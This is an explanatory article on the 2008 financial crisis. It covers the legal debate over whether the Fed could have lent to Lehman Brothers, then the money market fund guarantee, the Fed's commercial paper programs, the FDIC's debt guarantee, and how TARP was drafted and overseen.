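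The $88 billion figure depends on several guesses. Ball assumes that JPMorgan would have kept handling Lehman's repos and that depositors at Lehman's small banks would have stayed. JPMorgan's chief executive had threatened to stop doing business with Lehman on Monday if it had no buyer. Ball thinks the Fed could have persuaded JPMorgan to continue, as it did for the broker-dealer, or lent to Lehman directly. The worst-case calculation doesn't require these guesses, but it does depend on what the assets were worth.

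### How much was Lehman worth?

Lehman reported a net worth of $28 billion. Nearly everyone agrees that this was too high, but they disagree about by how much. Most of Lehman's assets were cash owed to it or securities with visible market prices. Ball finds that the values of about $62 billion of assets in Lehman's May accounts, mainly real estate, mortgages and stakes in private companies, depended on the firm's own judgment.

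Possible buyers and lenders checked these values during the final weekend. Barclays thought Lehman had overstated its assets by $23 billion to $27 billion. Three of the Wall Street firms considering the $40 billion financing found that real estate alone was overstated by $19 billion to $22 billion, before they had looked at the private companies. Bank of America thought the losses would wipe out Lehman's net worth. Ball combines these estimates into a net worth between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. He adds that panic prices were probably below what the assets would eventually pay, so Lehman was probably solvent in the longer run.

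All of this work was done in a great hurry. The bidders also had a reason to value the assets low, because a low valuation strengthened their negotiating position. Ball's argument about the assets' eventual value rests partly on figures that Lehman's finance chief gave to analysts five days before the bankruptcy, when he badly needed to reassure them.

Other estimates are far worse. The accounting firm Duff and Phelps, working for Valukas, put Lehman's net worth at about minus $35 billion. It started from the market prices of Lehman's own shares and bonds, and Ball objects that those prices already reflected the expected damage of a bankruptcy. For example, a firm with $100 billion of assets and $96 billion of debts is solvent. But if investors become sure that it will go bankrupt, and that bankruptcy will destroy $20 billion of its value, its shares and bonds together will sell for $80 billion.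 The method would then put the firm's net worth at minus $16 billion. Ball is right, so the Duff and Phelps figure is a poor guide to what Lehman's assets were worth.

William Cline and Joseph Gagnon estimated in 2013 that Lehman's net worth was between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz cite this estimate in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* and call Ball's range "very hopeful". They note that Lehman had opened its books to investors around the world for months and found no buyer except Barclays.

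The table applies Ball's test to each estimate. The last column is net worth plus the $115 billion of long-term debt, giving the collateral left over in the worst possible run.

| Valuation | Lehman's net worth | Collateral left over |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman's own accounts | $28 billion | $143 billion |
| With Barclays' corrections | $1 billion to $5 billion | $116 billion to $120 billion |
| Ball's range | −$2 billion to $13 billion | $113 billion to $128 billion |
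| Duff and Phelps | −$35 billion | $80 billion |
| $70 billion of doubtful assets worth nothing | −$42 billion | $73 billion |
| Cline and Gagnon, better end | −$100 billion | $15 billion |
| Cline and Gagnon, worse end | −$200 billion | −$85 billion |

Most of the dispute over Lehman's solvency therefore does not affect whether the Fed would have had enough collateral. Lehman could have been insolvent by tens of billions of dollars and still have covered the loan. Ball's conclusion fails only if Lehman overstated its assets by more than $143 billion, so only the part of Cline and Gagnon's range above about that amount matters here.

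Their estimate draws on what happened to Lehman in bankruptcy. In March 2014 its estate had $304 billion of accepted claims and $86 billion to distribute, a gap of $218 billion. Ball attributes the gap to the bankruptcy itself, which began with no preparation. Trading partners canceled derivatives contracts on terms that cost Lehman an estimated $50 billion to $75 billion. The broker-dealer's assets lost about $30 billion during the week of panic before the sale to Barclays, which then bought them for $8 billion to $13 billion less than they were worth. These losses total $88 billion to $118 billion, about half of the gap. Ball cannot put a number on the rest, which includes losses on hundreds of abandoned property projects, and he says more research is needed.

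The unexplained half is the best evidence against Ball. It may consist of further damage from the bankruptcy, or of losses already hidden in Lehman's books. Valukas found no sign of hidden losses on the scale that Cline and Gagnon propose, though he did not review everything. For most types of asset, he lacked evidence that Lehman's valuations were unreasonable. He estimated that Lehman had overvalued its best-known bad investment, the apartment owner Archstone, by at most $400 million. In 2014 the *New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that New York Fed staff had reached a preliminary finding in Lehman's final days that the firm was solvent, and that their superiors never heard of it. On balance, the people who examined the assets reached conclusions much closer to Ball's than to Cline and Gagnon's.

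### Lending into a run

Geithner's reply to Ball does not depend on any particular estimate of Lehman's net worth. In 2019 he wrote that the Fed could not "magically turn that long-term debt into equity to absorb the losses". The Fed might have had to replace some $500 billion of short-term funding and would have ended up owning assets that Lehman had once valued at $600 billion, while customers and staff left and the business decayed. Ball's test covers only one weekend, and the $113 billion surplus it found could have shrunk every week that the run continued.

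Baxter adds that a loan of fixed size would not have stopped the run. JPMorgan had guaranteed Bear's trades without limit, and only a similar guarantee could have persuaded Lehman's trading partners to keep trading with it. The Fed could not lawfully give one, because no amount of collateral can secure an unlimited guarantee. Without a buyer, he said, a loan would have been a "bridge to nowhere". The Yale New Bagehot Project reports that Geithner, Baxter and Bernanke all hold versions of this view. Bernanke told Valukas that a loan would have repaid Lehman's trading partners in full without saving the company.

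This is a serious argument against the loan, but most of it concerns policy rather than law. Section 13(3) did not require that a loan save the borrower. Geithner concedes that it also had no explicit solvency test, but argues that the Fed still should not use its loans to sustain firms that are not viable. A loan that pays off the creditors who run and leaves the firm to close in six months may be a bad use of public money, but with enough collateral it would have been lawful. The Fed did not always insist that the borrower survive, since it lent to Lehman's broker-dealer so that the unit could wind down and sell most of its business.

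Cecchetti and Schoenholtz give other reasons not to lend to an insolvent firm, including fairness between creditors. In Ball's worst case, where all $70 billion of doubtful assets are worth nothing, the Fed's loan would repay every short-term creditor in full. After the Fed recovered its $457 billion, $73 billion would remain for bondholders owed $115 billion, or about 63 cents on the dollar. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz argue in Money and Banking that elected officials, not central bankers, should make such choices. Ball could answer that the bondholders did much worse in the actual bankruptcy, where the estate had about 28 cents for each dollar of accepted claims.

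They also worry about stigma. If the Fed lends to insolvent firms, people will suspect every borrower of being insolvent, and sound firms will stop using the facility. Lehman seems to have avoided the PDCF over the summer partly because it feared looking weak. After September 15, however, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley borrowed tens of billions from the Fed and survived. They also raised private capital and became bank holding companies under closer Fed supervision, so their survival shows only that a firm can borrow heavily from the Fed without failing.

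### What the law required

Everyone agrees that the Fed needed security "to the satisfaction" of the lending Reserve Bank. The narrower legal dispute is over how much discretion those words left. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* reproduces an exchange between two scholars. One calls the legal barrier "pure spin", arguing that the discretion was almost complete and that courts had no obvious way to review it. The other, Philip Wallach, reads the clause to mean that the Fed may lend only against collateral it genuinely believes to be sound.

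Wallach's reading is better, because a condition that officials could meet just by saying they had met it would not constrain them. Under that reading, however, whether the Fed could legally have lent depends on what officials honestly believed about the collateral, and they have never shown that they worked out whether it was sufficient. They have said many times that they thought Lehman was insolvent, but as the table shows, that does not settle whether the collateral was sufficient.

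The Fed's lawyers also took a generous view of collateral in other cases. In an October 2008 memo on a later lending program, the Board's legal staff wrote that a Reserve Bank could accept "collateral of any value", even collateral worth less than the loan at current prices. The lawyers still required an expectation of repayment, but in March the Fed had counted on waiting years for Bear's mortgage assets to recover. No official has explained why the Fed could not have done the same for Lehman. The collateral the Fed took from Lehman's broker-dealer included low-rated bonds, shares and about $5 billion of illiquid paper that Lehman's employees called "goat poo" in emails. The 20% haircut and the expected sale to Barclays made those loans safer than the collateral suggests, but the Fed was plainly willing to accept doubtful collateral when it wanted to lend.

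So the Fed probably could have lent lawfully to the parent, at least for some weeks. The case is much stronger for overnight loans through the PDCF than for the unlimited guarantee that Baxter describes. Overnight loans would also have let the Fed stop lending on any evening if the collateral ran low.

Equitable Growth's post raises a different possibility, that a central bank should sometimes act without authority and take responsibility afterward. When Parliament restricted the Bank of England's power to issue notes in 1844, Prime Minister Robert Peel expected that in a bad enough panic officials would break the limit and the government would let them. He preferred this to writing the emergency power into law, because bankers who could count on it would take more risks. Bernanke rejected the idea that the Fed should act without authority. An official who breaks the law and is later forgiven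 has acted legitimately but illegally, and he cannot know in advance that he will be forgiven.

### Why the officials refused

Ball's claim about motive is separate from his claim about law, because the Fed could have had the power to lend and sincerely believed that it did not. He argues that it did not hold that belief at the time. He finds little about whether the collateral would be sufficient, and nothing about section 13(3), in the surviving records of the Fed staff's planning for Lehman.

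Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman and that Fed officials deferred to him. The public had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns and over the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the week before, and he ruled out aid to Lehman, saying "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks officials underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would do. Bernanke later said he had known the failure would be a catastrophe, but Ball finds that this does not fit what Bernanke and his colleagues said shortly before the bankruptcy, or the Fed's discussion of Lehman on September 16.

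The evidence on motive is good but incomplete. The commission and Valukas could both compel people to produce documents, and they interviewed hundreds of witnesses, so a written legal analysis of a Lehman loan would probably have come to light. But officials made many of that weekend's decisions by telephone and in person. Ruling out public money also put pressure on the Wall Street firms to pay, and Paulson would have done so whether or not he thought a loan was legal. Officials could have refused for political reasons and also believed that the law supported their refusal.

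The legal explanation also reflects poorly on the officials. If it is true, they watched a vital firm weaken for six months and reached September with no lawful way to support or close it. Equitable Growth's post calls this "central banking malpractice". Baxter later partly accepted the criticism, saying that one could fault the Fed for not devising another plan in June, July or August, but that it could not have done so in one day.

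### The damage, and whether a loan would have prevented it

Within hours, the collapse of Lehman's London unit left the New York broker-dealer unable to settle billions of dollars of trades with it. Bryan Marsal, who took over the bankrupt parent, said that for 90 days his staff did not know whom the company owed money or which assets it owned. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley began to lose their own repo lenders. A money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt could no longer pay its investors in full, which started a run on other funds. On September 21 the Fed gave the London units of Goldman, Morgan Stanley and Merrill the access to the PDCF that it had refused Lehman's London unit a week earlier.

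Cecchetti and Schoenholtz doubt that saving Lehman would have done more than delay what followed. They cite a New York University estimate of how much capital American financial firms would have lacked in a severe crisis. The estimated shortfall peaked at more than $900 billion at the end of July 2008, six weeks before Lehman failed, and Lehman was not among the ten firms with the largest shortfalls. They think the financial system was so vulnerable that some other firm would soon have triggered a similar crisis.

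AIG was running out of cash before Lehman failed. On September 12, the insurer told the New York Fed that it had five to ten days of cash left, and on September 16, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. But the run on money market funds began with losses on Lehman's debt, and the panic after the filing helped scare off a group of banks that had been preparing a $75 billion private loan to AIG. A loan to Lehman would not have covered a $900 billion shortfall, but it could have prevented a disorderly bankruptcy in the week AIG ran out of cash and given officials several weeks to arrange a sale or an orderly closure.

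## Guaranteeing money funds and lending to whole markets, September to November 2008

The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, a type of fund that buys low-risk, short-term debt and lets investors withdraw their money quickly. In September 2008 it held about $62 billion, including $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. Money market funds try to keep every share worth exactly $1, and many people and companies treated them as bank accounts that paid a little more interest, although the shares were uninsured. On September 16, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the fund reported that its shares were worth 97 cents. It had "broken the buck," meaning that its share value had fallen below 99.5 cents, which had happened to only one fund before.

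Lehman's debt was about 1.3% of the Reserve Primary Fund, so losing all of it should have cost investors about 1.3 cents on each $1 share. But when a fund pays $1 a share to everyone who leaves, the whole loss falls on those who stay. If investors with $25 billion leave first, the remaining shares are worth 97.9 cents. If $50 billion leaves, they are worth 93.5 cents. Investors in other funds could not be sure what their funds held, so they also had reason to leave early. According to the Yale New Bagehot Project, investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds between September 10 and October 1, including from funds that had seemed safer than the Reserve Primary Fund.

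### How the run reached ordinary companies

In the first half of 2008, money market funds held nearly 40% of commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that large companies sell to raise cash. Many corporations get their operating money from this market, according to the Cleveland Fed's *A New Role for the Exchange Stabilization Fund*.

Suppose a manufacturer spends $100 million on wages and parts in July, and its customers will pay in November. It covers the gap by selling 60-day commercial paper, and in September it plans to repay the buyers by selling new paper. But the funds that usually buy its paper need all their cash to repay departing investors. The company must find $100 million on the day the old paper comes due. It can ask its bank, but banks are short of cash too. Otherwise it has to run down inventories, pay suppliers late or miss a payroll, even though it is profitable and has never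 owned a mortgage security.

On September 16 and 17, investors took $169 billion out of "prime" money market funds, which lend mainly to companies and banks, and put $89 billion into money market funds that buy government debt. That $89 billion stayed in the industry, but companies could no longer borrow it.

Rescuing only the Reserve Primary Fund would have done little for the manufacturer, because investors were leaving prime funds in general. Officials had to support a whole market, but none of the three agencies had a law written for that purpose.

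### The dollar fund and the money market guarantee

On September 18, Paulson asked the President to let him use the Treasury's dollar fund, the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF). The next day, President Bush's *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2008) approved up to $50 billion. The Treasury announced its guarantee of money funds that day, three days after the Reserve Primary Fund broke the buck, and opened it on September 29.

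The guarantee covered only what investors held at the close of business on September 19, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2008). This kept people from moving bank deposits into the funds to get the guarantee. For the first three months, a fund paid 0.01% of its value, or 0.015% if its shares were worth less than 99.75 cents. Funds already below 99.5 cents could not join, which excluded the Reserve Primary Fund.

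To make a claim, a fund had to shut down and sell its assets. The Treasury would then pay investors any shortfall below $1 a share. The guarantee's designers thought of this as "death insurance", because it gave a fund's parent company a strong reason to cover small losses itself.

The Treasury based the guarantee on a law about exchange rates. The law requires the Secretary's dealings in currencies, credit and securities to be consistent with the country's obligations to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "on orderly exchange arrangements and a stable system of exchange rates". The Treasury therefore had to show that the guarantee counted as dealing in credit or securities and that it was consistent with those obligations.

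On the question of dealing, the Treasury argued that its guarantee was an instrument of credit. Alvarez and colleagues describe the program as an agreement to buy assets from the funds, which sounds more like dealing in securities. But the Treasury had advertised a guarantee of the share price, and insuring investors against loss is not obviously buying or selling.

According to Alvarez and colleagues, the run on money funds would force them to sell assets at low prices, which would weaken the American economy and push down the dollar. The damage would also spread to financial markets abroad. A guarantee that stopped the run would therefore help keep exchange rates stable.

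The wording gives this argument some support, because the law requires the Secretary's dealings to be consistent with the IMF obligations but doesn't require them to serve those obligations. Earlier Secretaries had also read the law broadly. The Cleveland Fed notes that the ESF lent to Yugoslavia in 1988 and Hungary in 1990, although their currencies mattered little to the American economy.

But almost any serious trouble in the American economy can move the dollar. If that is enough, the law's reference to exchange rates hardly limits the Secretary's use of the ESF in a domestic crisis. When the Treasury announced the program, it paraphrased the IMF obligations as obligations "to promote international financial stability", which is much broader than the law's wording. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to monitor the rescues, raised the same concern about other domestic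 uses and criticized the Treasury for giving no legal analysis to defend its authority. The Treasury's reading is possible, but it weakens the law's limit so much that the Treasury should have explained it in public.

The guarantee was also far larger than the money behind it. Participating funds held more than $3.2 trillion, so $50 billion came to about 1.6 cents for each dollar in the funds. If all of them had lost 3 cents a share, as the Reserve Primary Fund did, covering the loss would have taken about $96 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed, less than $17 billion of the ESF was in dollars. To pay more, the Treasury would have had to sell foreign currency or exchange it for dollars at the Fed. Some Fed officials had long objected that such exchanges were loans to the Treasury that Congress had not authorized.

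The Treasury expected small losses because it thought the funds were mostly illiquid rather than insolvent. Withdrawals from prime funds slowed sharply within days of the announcement. Scholars disagree about how much the guarantee contributed, because the Fed started its own program on the same day. No fund made a claim, and the Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees before the program ended in September 2009.

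The Treasury did, however, spend $3.6 billion from the ESF on a related rescue. A second Reserve fund, which held mainly government-backed debt, had suspended withdrawals. In November 2008 the Treasury agreed to buy any securities the fund could not sell, and it bought them in January 2009. It expected no loss, but the purchase probably prevented a claim on the guarantee. The Treasury made the agreement more than a month after Congress had barred new ESF guarantees for money market funds, but maintained that its original approval covered the purchase.

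### Counting fees as collateral

The program that the Fed announced on September 19 lent banks money to buy commercial paper from money market funds. The paper was backed by assets such as loans, and selling it gave the funds cash to pay departing investors. The lending peaked at $152 billion on October 1. But the program did not help the manufacturer in the earlier example, which needed a buyer for new paper with no assets behind it.

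In October the Fed created the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, which lent money to a special purpose vehicle (SPV) to buy three-month paper directly from companies. Both programs relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act and were broad-based facilities, open to a class of borrowers on common terms.

The Fed therefore needed evidence that private credit was unavailable. For a single firm, it could check whether lenders had turned the firm down. Alvarez and colleagues explain that for whole markets, the Fed relied on signs that lending was shrinking and interest rates were rising. It also set rates that would become unattractive once markets recovered. Using market-wide evidence was practical with hundreds of borrowers, but it allowed some healthy companies to borrow without showing that they had no alternative.

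The requirement for security was harder to meet. The loan had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured", and much commercial paper is only a company's promise to pay. The Fed first planned for private investors to own the vehicle and take the first losses, as JPMorgan had done in Maiden Lane, but the panic scared them off too. The Fed's lawyers then reasoned that an endorsement, a third party's promise to pay, is a kind of insurance. They built an insurance fund from the companies' own fees:

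1. Every company that sold paper to the vehicle paid a fee.
2. A company whose paper had no collateral also paid a special premium, which the Fed based on the losses it expected.
3. The vehicle kept the fees and premiums in a pool to cover losses on unsecured paper.
4. The Fed counted each company's promise to pay, together with the pool, as adequate security for its loan to the vehicle.

For example, suppose 100 companies each sell $1 billion of unsecured paper and pay 1% into the pool. The pool then holds $1 billion, enough to cover the loss if one company defaults and repays nothing. If two companies do so, the Fed loses $1 billion.

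The arrangement made sense as insurance, since the program took only highly rated paper and the companies that repaid would cover the few that did not. But it could not have covered many defaults at once, which are most likely in a deep slump.

It was much weaker as a reading of the law. An endorser normally puts up its own money, but the borrowers funded this pool. Any lender charges risky borrowers more and uses the extra income to cover defaults. If that income counts as security, an unsecured loan becomes a secured one once the lender charges enough, and the collateral requirement loses most of its meaning.

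The Fed's lawyers could reply that the law lets the lending Reserve Bank decide whether a loan is adequately secured, and that the Fed had good reason to expect repayment. That is a fair defense, but it means the real test was expected repayment rather than collateral. Weeks earlier, officials had refused to lend to Lehman's parent company, and they later gave a lack of collateral as the reason.

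The Board approved each of these market-wide programs by the supermajority that section 13(3) required. The vehicle's holdings of commercial paper reached about $351 billion in January 2009 and fell to $39 billion by October, as companies found private buyers again. Another Fed facility, meant to finance purchases of assets from money market investors, made no loans.

In November 2008 the Fed announced a program to lend against securities backed by credit card debt, student loans and small business loans, because the market for those securities had almost stopped working. The program was easier to defend legally because borrowers pledged actual collateral.

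### From one failing bank to the whole banking system

Banks were also struggling to sell their own debt. In September 2008 they issued only $661 million of senior unsecured debt, 94% less than a year earlier. Several European governments had promised to guarantee their banks' debts, which threatened to put American banks at a disadvantage. On October 14 the FDIC announced the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program, which guaranteed new bank debt and gave unlimited insurance to checking accounts that paid no interest, which many businesses use for payroll.

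The FDIC relied on the systemic risk exception to create a program for nearly all banks. The boards of the FDIC and the Fed recommended using the exception, and Treasury Secretary Paulson made the formal determination on October 14, after consulting the President. The exception had first been used 15 days earlier, on September 29, when Paulson invoked it to help Citigroup buy the banking business of Wachovia, the country's fourth-largest banking organization.

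The exception releases the FDIC from the rule that it must handle a failed bank in the cheapest way. A healthy bank has no failure to handle, so it is hard to see what the exception would release the FDIC from in that case. The FDIC read the exception more broadly, as a separate power to act. On this reading, once the Secretary finds that following the rule would seriously harm the financial system, the FDIC may take other action to prevent that harm, and a threat to the whole system can justify helping all of it.

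Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), must review every use of the exception. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), GAO found "some support" for the agencies' reading but raised questions about it, because the program gave direct help to healthy banks, their parent companies and other affiliates, none of which had received such help before. GAO suggested that Congress clarify the law.

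The program reached even the finance arm of General Electric, which qualified as an affiliate of an insured bank. By late 2009, GE had issued about $55 billion of guaranteed debt, more than any participant except Citigroup. The broad reading fits the aim of preventing a collapse of the financial system, but it turns an exception to a spending limit into a general power to guarantee the debts of financial companies. Congress would probably have stated such a power explicitly if it had meant to grant it.

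The FDIC handled the legal question more openly than the Treasury did. Nine days after the announcement, it issued an interim rule with a legal analysis. In response to more than 700 comments, it agreed to pay as soon as a bank missed a payment, rather than after the bank failed, and it dropped the guarantee for debt lasting a month or less. It approved the final rule on November 21.

Participants issued $106 billion of guaranteed debt before the end of 2008. At the end of September 2009, $307 billion was outstanding, and the FDIC had collected $9.64 billion in fees. It expected to lose at most $2 million on the one default so far, although some guarantees would last until June 2012.

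### Helping a market instead of a firm

Helping a whole market spares officials from choosing a particular firm, and borrowers can use a program without looking desperate. To reduce the stigma of borrowing among banks, the Fed had begun in December 2007 to auction loans to many of them at once. The auctions required some legal creativity because the law required the Reserve Banks to set interest rates, subject to the Board's review. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the Fed compared the auction to the interest rate formula it used for seasonal loans to small banks in farming and vacation areas.

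But market-wide help also reaches firms that would have survived without it, and gives agencies less room to bargain. In the Bear Stearns rescue, the New York Fed could negotiate over a single portfolio. The FDIC considered charging riskier banks more for its debt guarantee but decided it did not have time to work out separate prices. It charged standard fees instead, so stronger banks partly paid for the risk of weaker ones.

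A guarantee for one market can also create demands for guarantees in others. On the day the Treasury announced its support for money market funds, the American Bankers Association complained that it gave the funds an advantage over banks. Two weeks later, partly in response, Congress raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. The FDIC then removed the limit for many business accounts. Each step had a reasonable purpose, but each also protected investors or depositors who had not paid for protection when they placed their money.

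These programs were also harder to challenge in court than the AIG rescue, over which shareholders sued because the Fed had demanded most of the company in return for its loan. A federal court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury, and being a taxpayer is rarely enough. The funds and companies that joined the market-wide programs did so voluntarily and benefited. Banks could argue that the money market guarantee drew deposits away from them, but they took their complaint to Paulson and Bernanke. Banks that declined the FDIC's debt guarantee might have had a case if the FDIC had charged them for its losses, as the law allowed, but by late 2009 the program's fees far exceeded its expected losses.

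Review outside the courts was weak too. The Cleveland Fed notes that no official except the President could review the Treasury's decisions about the ESF. The FDIC's exception had more safeguards, since the Treasury had to notify Congress and keep records for the auditors. But these duties began only when the Secretary made a formal determination. According to GAO, the agencies announced five actions that would have required a determination, and by April 2010 the Secretary had made only three. The other two announcements could still reassure investors and encourage them to take risks, even though the Treasury did not have to explain its reasons to Congress.

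## TARP: from asset purchases to bank shares and car makers

Between September 7 and September 19, 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman Brothers fail, lent to the insurer AIG and guaranteed money market funds. By then Paulson and Bernanke had asked congressional leaders for a new law.

One reason was that the rescues looked arbitrary. Murphy and Webel's (2008) analysis for Congress, *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*, reports that the refusal to save Lehman and the loan to AIG in the same week convinced some people that case-by-case decisions had to end. The rescues had not calmed investors either. In a single day that week, the gap between interest rates on commercial paper and on Treasury debt almost tripled.

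The agencies still had no power to buy bad assets or put capital into a firm, and a Fed loan could not replace a bank's lost equity.

### The three-page draft

The US Treasury's three-page *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) reached Congress on the weekend of September 20. It would have let the Secretary buy mortgages and mortgage-related securities from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose. He could have hired contractors "without regard to any other provision of law regarding public contracts". He would have had to consider the stability of markets and the protection of taxpayers, but the draft did not define either.

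The limit was $700 billion "outstanding at any one time", which is looser than a limit on total purchases. If the Treasury had bought $700 billion of securities and then sold $300 billion of them, it could have bought another $300 billion.

Section 8, which attracted the most criticism, provided that the Secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Courts can normally overturn a federal decision that breaks the statute behind it or has no reasonable basis. Under section 8, if the Secretary had paid a favored bank twice what its securities were worth, no court could have reviewed whether he had considered taxpayers' interests. Judges usually read such clauses as leaving constitutional claims open, so section 8 would mainly have blocked claims that the Secretary had broken the new law. The Treasury had a practical reason to want some protection,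 because a lawsuit from one disappointed bidder could have frozen an auction in the middle of a panic. But a limit on court orders could have prevented this without ending review altogether.

A second draft circulated on September 21. Murphy and Webel's comparison shows that it kept the ban on review but added some help for homeowners and a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The draft also let the Secretary buy any other financial instrument if he decided, in consultation with the Fed's chairman, that the purchase was necessary for financial stability. This clause later became the legal basis for buying bank shares and lending to car makers. On September 22, Dodd (2008), who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, produced a longer draft with sections on oversight and preventing foreclosures.

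### Defeat and passage

On Monday, September 29, the House rejected the negotiated bill by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 778 points that day, or about 7%. The Senate passed an amended version on Wednesday, and the House accepted it on Friday, October 3, by 263 votes to 171. President Bush signed it that afternoon, two weeks after officials had asked for it.

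The defeat did little to improve the bill's safeguards, most of which came from the week of negotiation before the first vote. The text that the US House of Representatives (2008) rejected on Monday already released the money in stages and provided for audits, an oversight board and court review. The Senate's additions, which helped to win votes, were a temporary increase in deposit insurance and numerous tax benefits, according to Mondaq's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008).

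When Congress voted the second time, it had just seen share prices fall after the first vote failed. Members could still have rejected the bill, but they had little time to work out how the Treasury might use its wording. Passing the law did not stop the panic, and the Dow lost another 18% in the following week.

### What Congress authorized

The *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The act kept the $700 billion figure but changed most of the other terms.

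| | Treasury draft, September 20 | Act, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets issued by September 17, 2008 | Mortgage-related assets issued by March 14, 2008, and any other financial instrument that met certain conditions |
| Money available | Up to $700 billion from the start | $250 billion, then $350 billion, then $700 billion |
| End of buying power | Two years after enactment | December 31, 2009, or up to October 3, 2010, if the Secretary extended it |
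| Regular reports to Congress | Within three months, then twice a year | Within 60 days, then every 30 days, with extra reports for each $50 billion committed |
| Court review | None | Allowed, with limited remedies |
| Public share in gains | Not required | Warrants or senior debt required from most sellers |
| Limits on executive pay | None | Some, depending on the type of purchase |

The act defined "troubled assets" in two ways. The first covered mortgages and related securities issued on or before March 14, 2008, the day of the Fed's first loan to Bear Stearns. The cutoff kept banks from creating new bad mortgages to sell to the government.

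The second was the catch-all from the September 21 draft. It covered any other financial instrument whose purchase the Secretary found "necessary to promote financial market stability". He had to consult the Fed's chairman first and send his finding to Congress in writing, but neither could veto it. The instrument did not have to be issued before a cutoff date, be connected to mortgages, or even be troubled in the ordinary sense, so a newly issued share in a healthy bank could qualify.

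The staged release gave Congress less control than it appeared to. The Treasury could use $250 billion immediately, and another $100 billion once the President certified that it was needed. For the remaining $350 billion, he had to send Congress a plan and wait 15 days. Congress could block the money only by enacting a joint resolution, which the President could veto. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so slightly more than a third of either could keep the money available. The procedure did force a public debate halfway through the program.

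The act's original pay limits were mild. When the Treasury bought directly from a firm and received a meaningful stake in it, the firm could not reward its five top executives for taking unnecessary risks. It also had to recover bonuses based on false accounts and stop paying golden parachutes (large sums for departing executives). Firms that sold more than $300 million of assets, at least partly through auctions, only had to leave golden parachutes out of new contracts. Congress tightened the rules in the February 2009 stimulus act. According to the US Code, the new rules banned most bonuses for top earners, except restricted stock worth up to a third of their annual pay. They applied to any firm that still owed TARP money, so banks that had agreed to terms in October had to accept stricter ones four months later.

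### Who watched the Treasury

The act gave oversight to several bodies, each with different powers:

- The special inspector general had $50 million to audit and investigate TARP and reported to Congress every quarter. The President nominated the inspector general and the Senate confirmed the choice.
- The Congressional Oversight Panel had five members, chosen by party leaders in Congress. It could hold hearings and request information from agencies, and it reported every 30 days.
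- GAO had offices inside the Treasury and access to TARP's records. It audited the accounts every year and reported on the program at least every 60 days.
- The Financial Stability Oversight Board consisted of the Treasury Secretary, the Fed's chairman, the housing secretary and the heads of two regulators. It had authority to ensure that TARP's policies fit the law's purposes.

The board could intervene most directly, but it was the least independent, since its members included the Secretary and his partner in the rescues, the Fed's chairman. The other three could criticize a purchase but not stop it. They were still a large improvement on the weak review of the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF).

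Congress restored court review with similar limits. Judges could find a decision arbitrary or unlawful, but they could not issue an injunction against asset purchases unless the purchases violated the Constitution. Any injunction they issued was automatically suspended for at least three days. Firms that sold assets to the Treasury had little right to sue over the program.

The act also placed controls on the older emergency powers. It required the Fed to report every section 13(3) loan to Congress within seven days and barred the Treasury from using the ESF for new guarantees of money market funds.

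### Why shares support more lending

Within ten days of the vote, the Treasury had decided to buy shares in banks instead of their mortgage securities. A simplified balance sheet illustrates the main reason.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of debts and $10 billion of equity, and its lenders and regulators insist on $10 of equity for every $100 of assets. The bank is at its limit, so it cannot borrow more to make new loans. The government has $5 billion to spend and can use it in three ways:

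1. It buys mortgage securities at their market value of $5 billion. The bank exchanges securities for cash and can lend that cash. Its equity stays at $10 billion, so it cannot expand any further.
2. It pays $5 billion for securities worth only $3 billion. The extra $2 billion is a gift that raises the bank's equity to $12 billion.
3. It buys $5 billion of new shares. The bank keeps all its old assets, and its equity rises to $15 billion.

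| Use of $5 billion | Equity afterward | Maximum assets | New lending possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy securities at market value | $10 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Overpay for securities by $2 billion | $12 billion | $120 billion | $23 billion |
| Buy new shares | $15 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |

If the government buys $5 billion of shares, the bank can lend that money and another $45 billion that it borrows. The government also owns shares that may rise in value, whereas in the second case it has given $2 billion to the bank's existing owners.

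The act also made overpaying awkward, because it told the Secretary to buy at the lowest price consistent with the act's purposes. But a bank that sold at a low price would gain little or no equity. Every mortgage security was also different, so auctions would have taken a long time to design, whereas the Treasury could use the same contract to buy shares in many banks.

The best argument for buying assets was that it might raise the prices of similar assets across the market. Murphy and Webel counted about $2.6 trillion of mortgage securities without government backing. If purchases had lifted their prices by 5%, holders, including banks that sold nothing to the Treasury, would have gained $130 billion. But $700 billion could have bought only about a quarter of these securities at face value, and nobody knew whether buying that many would raise the price of the rest.

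The table shows the most a bank could lend. A frightened bank might keep the new capital as protection against losses, and the act did not require it to lend more. To lend the full amount, a bank also had to borrow the other $45 billion. The FDIC's guarantee of new bank debt, announced the day after the October 13 meeting, made that borrowing much easier.

### Nine banks on October 13

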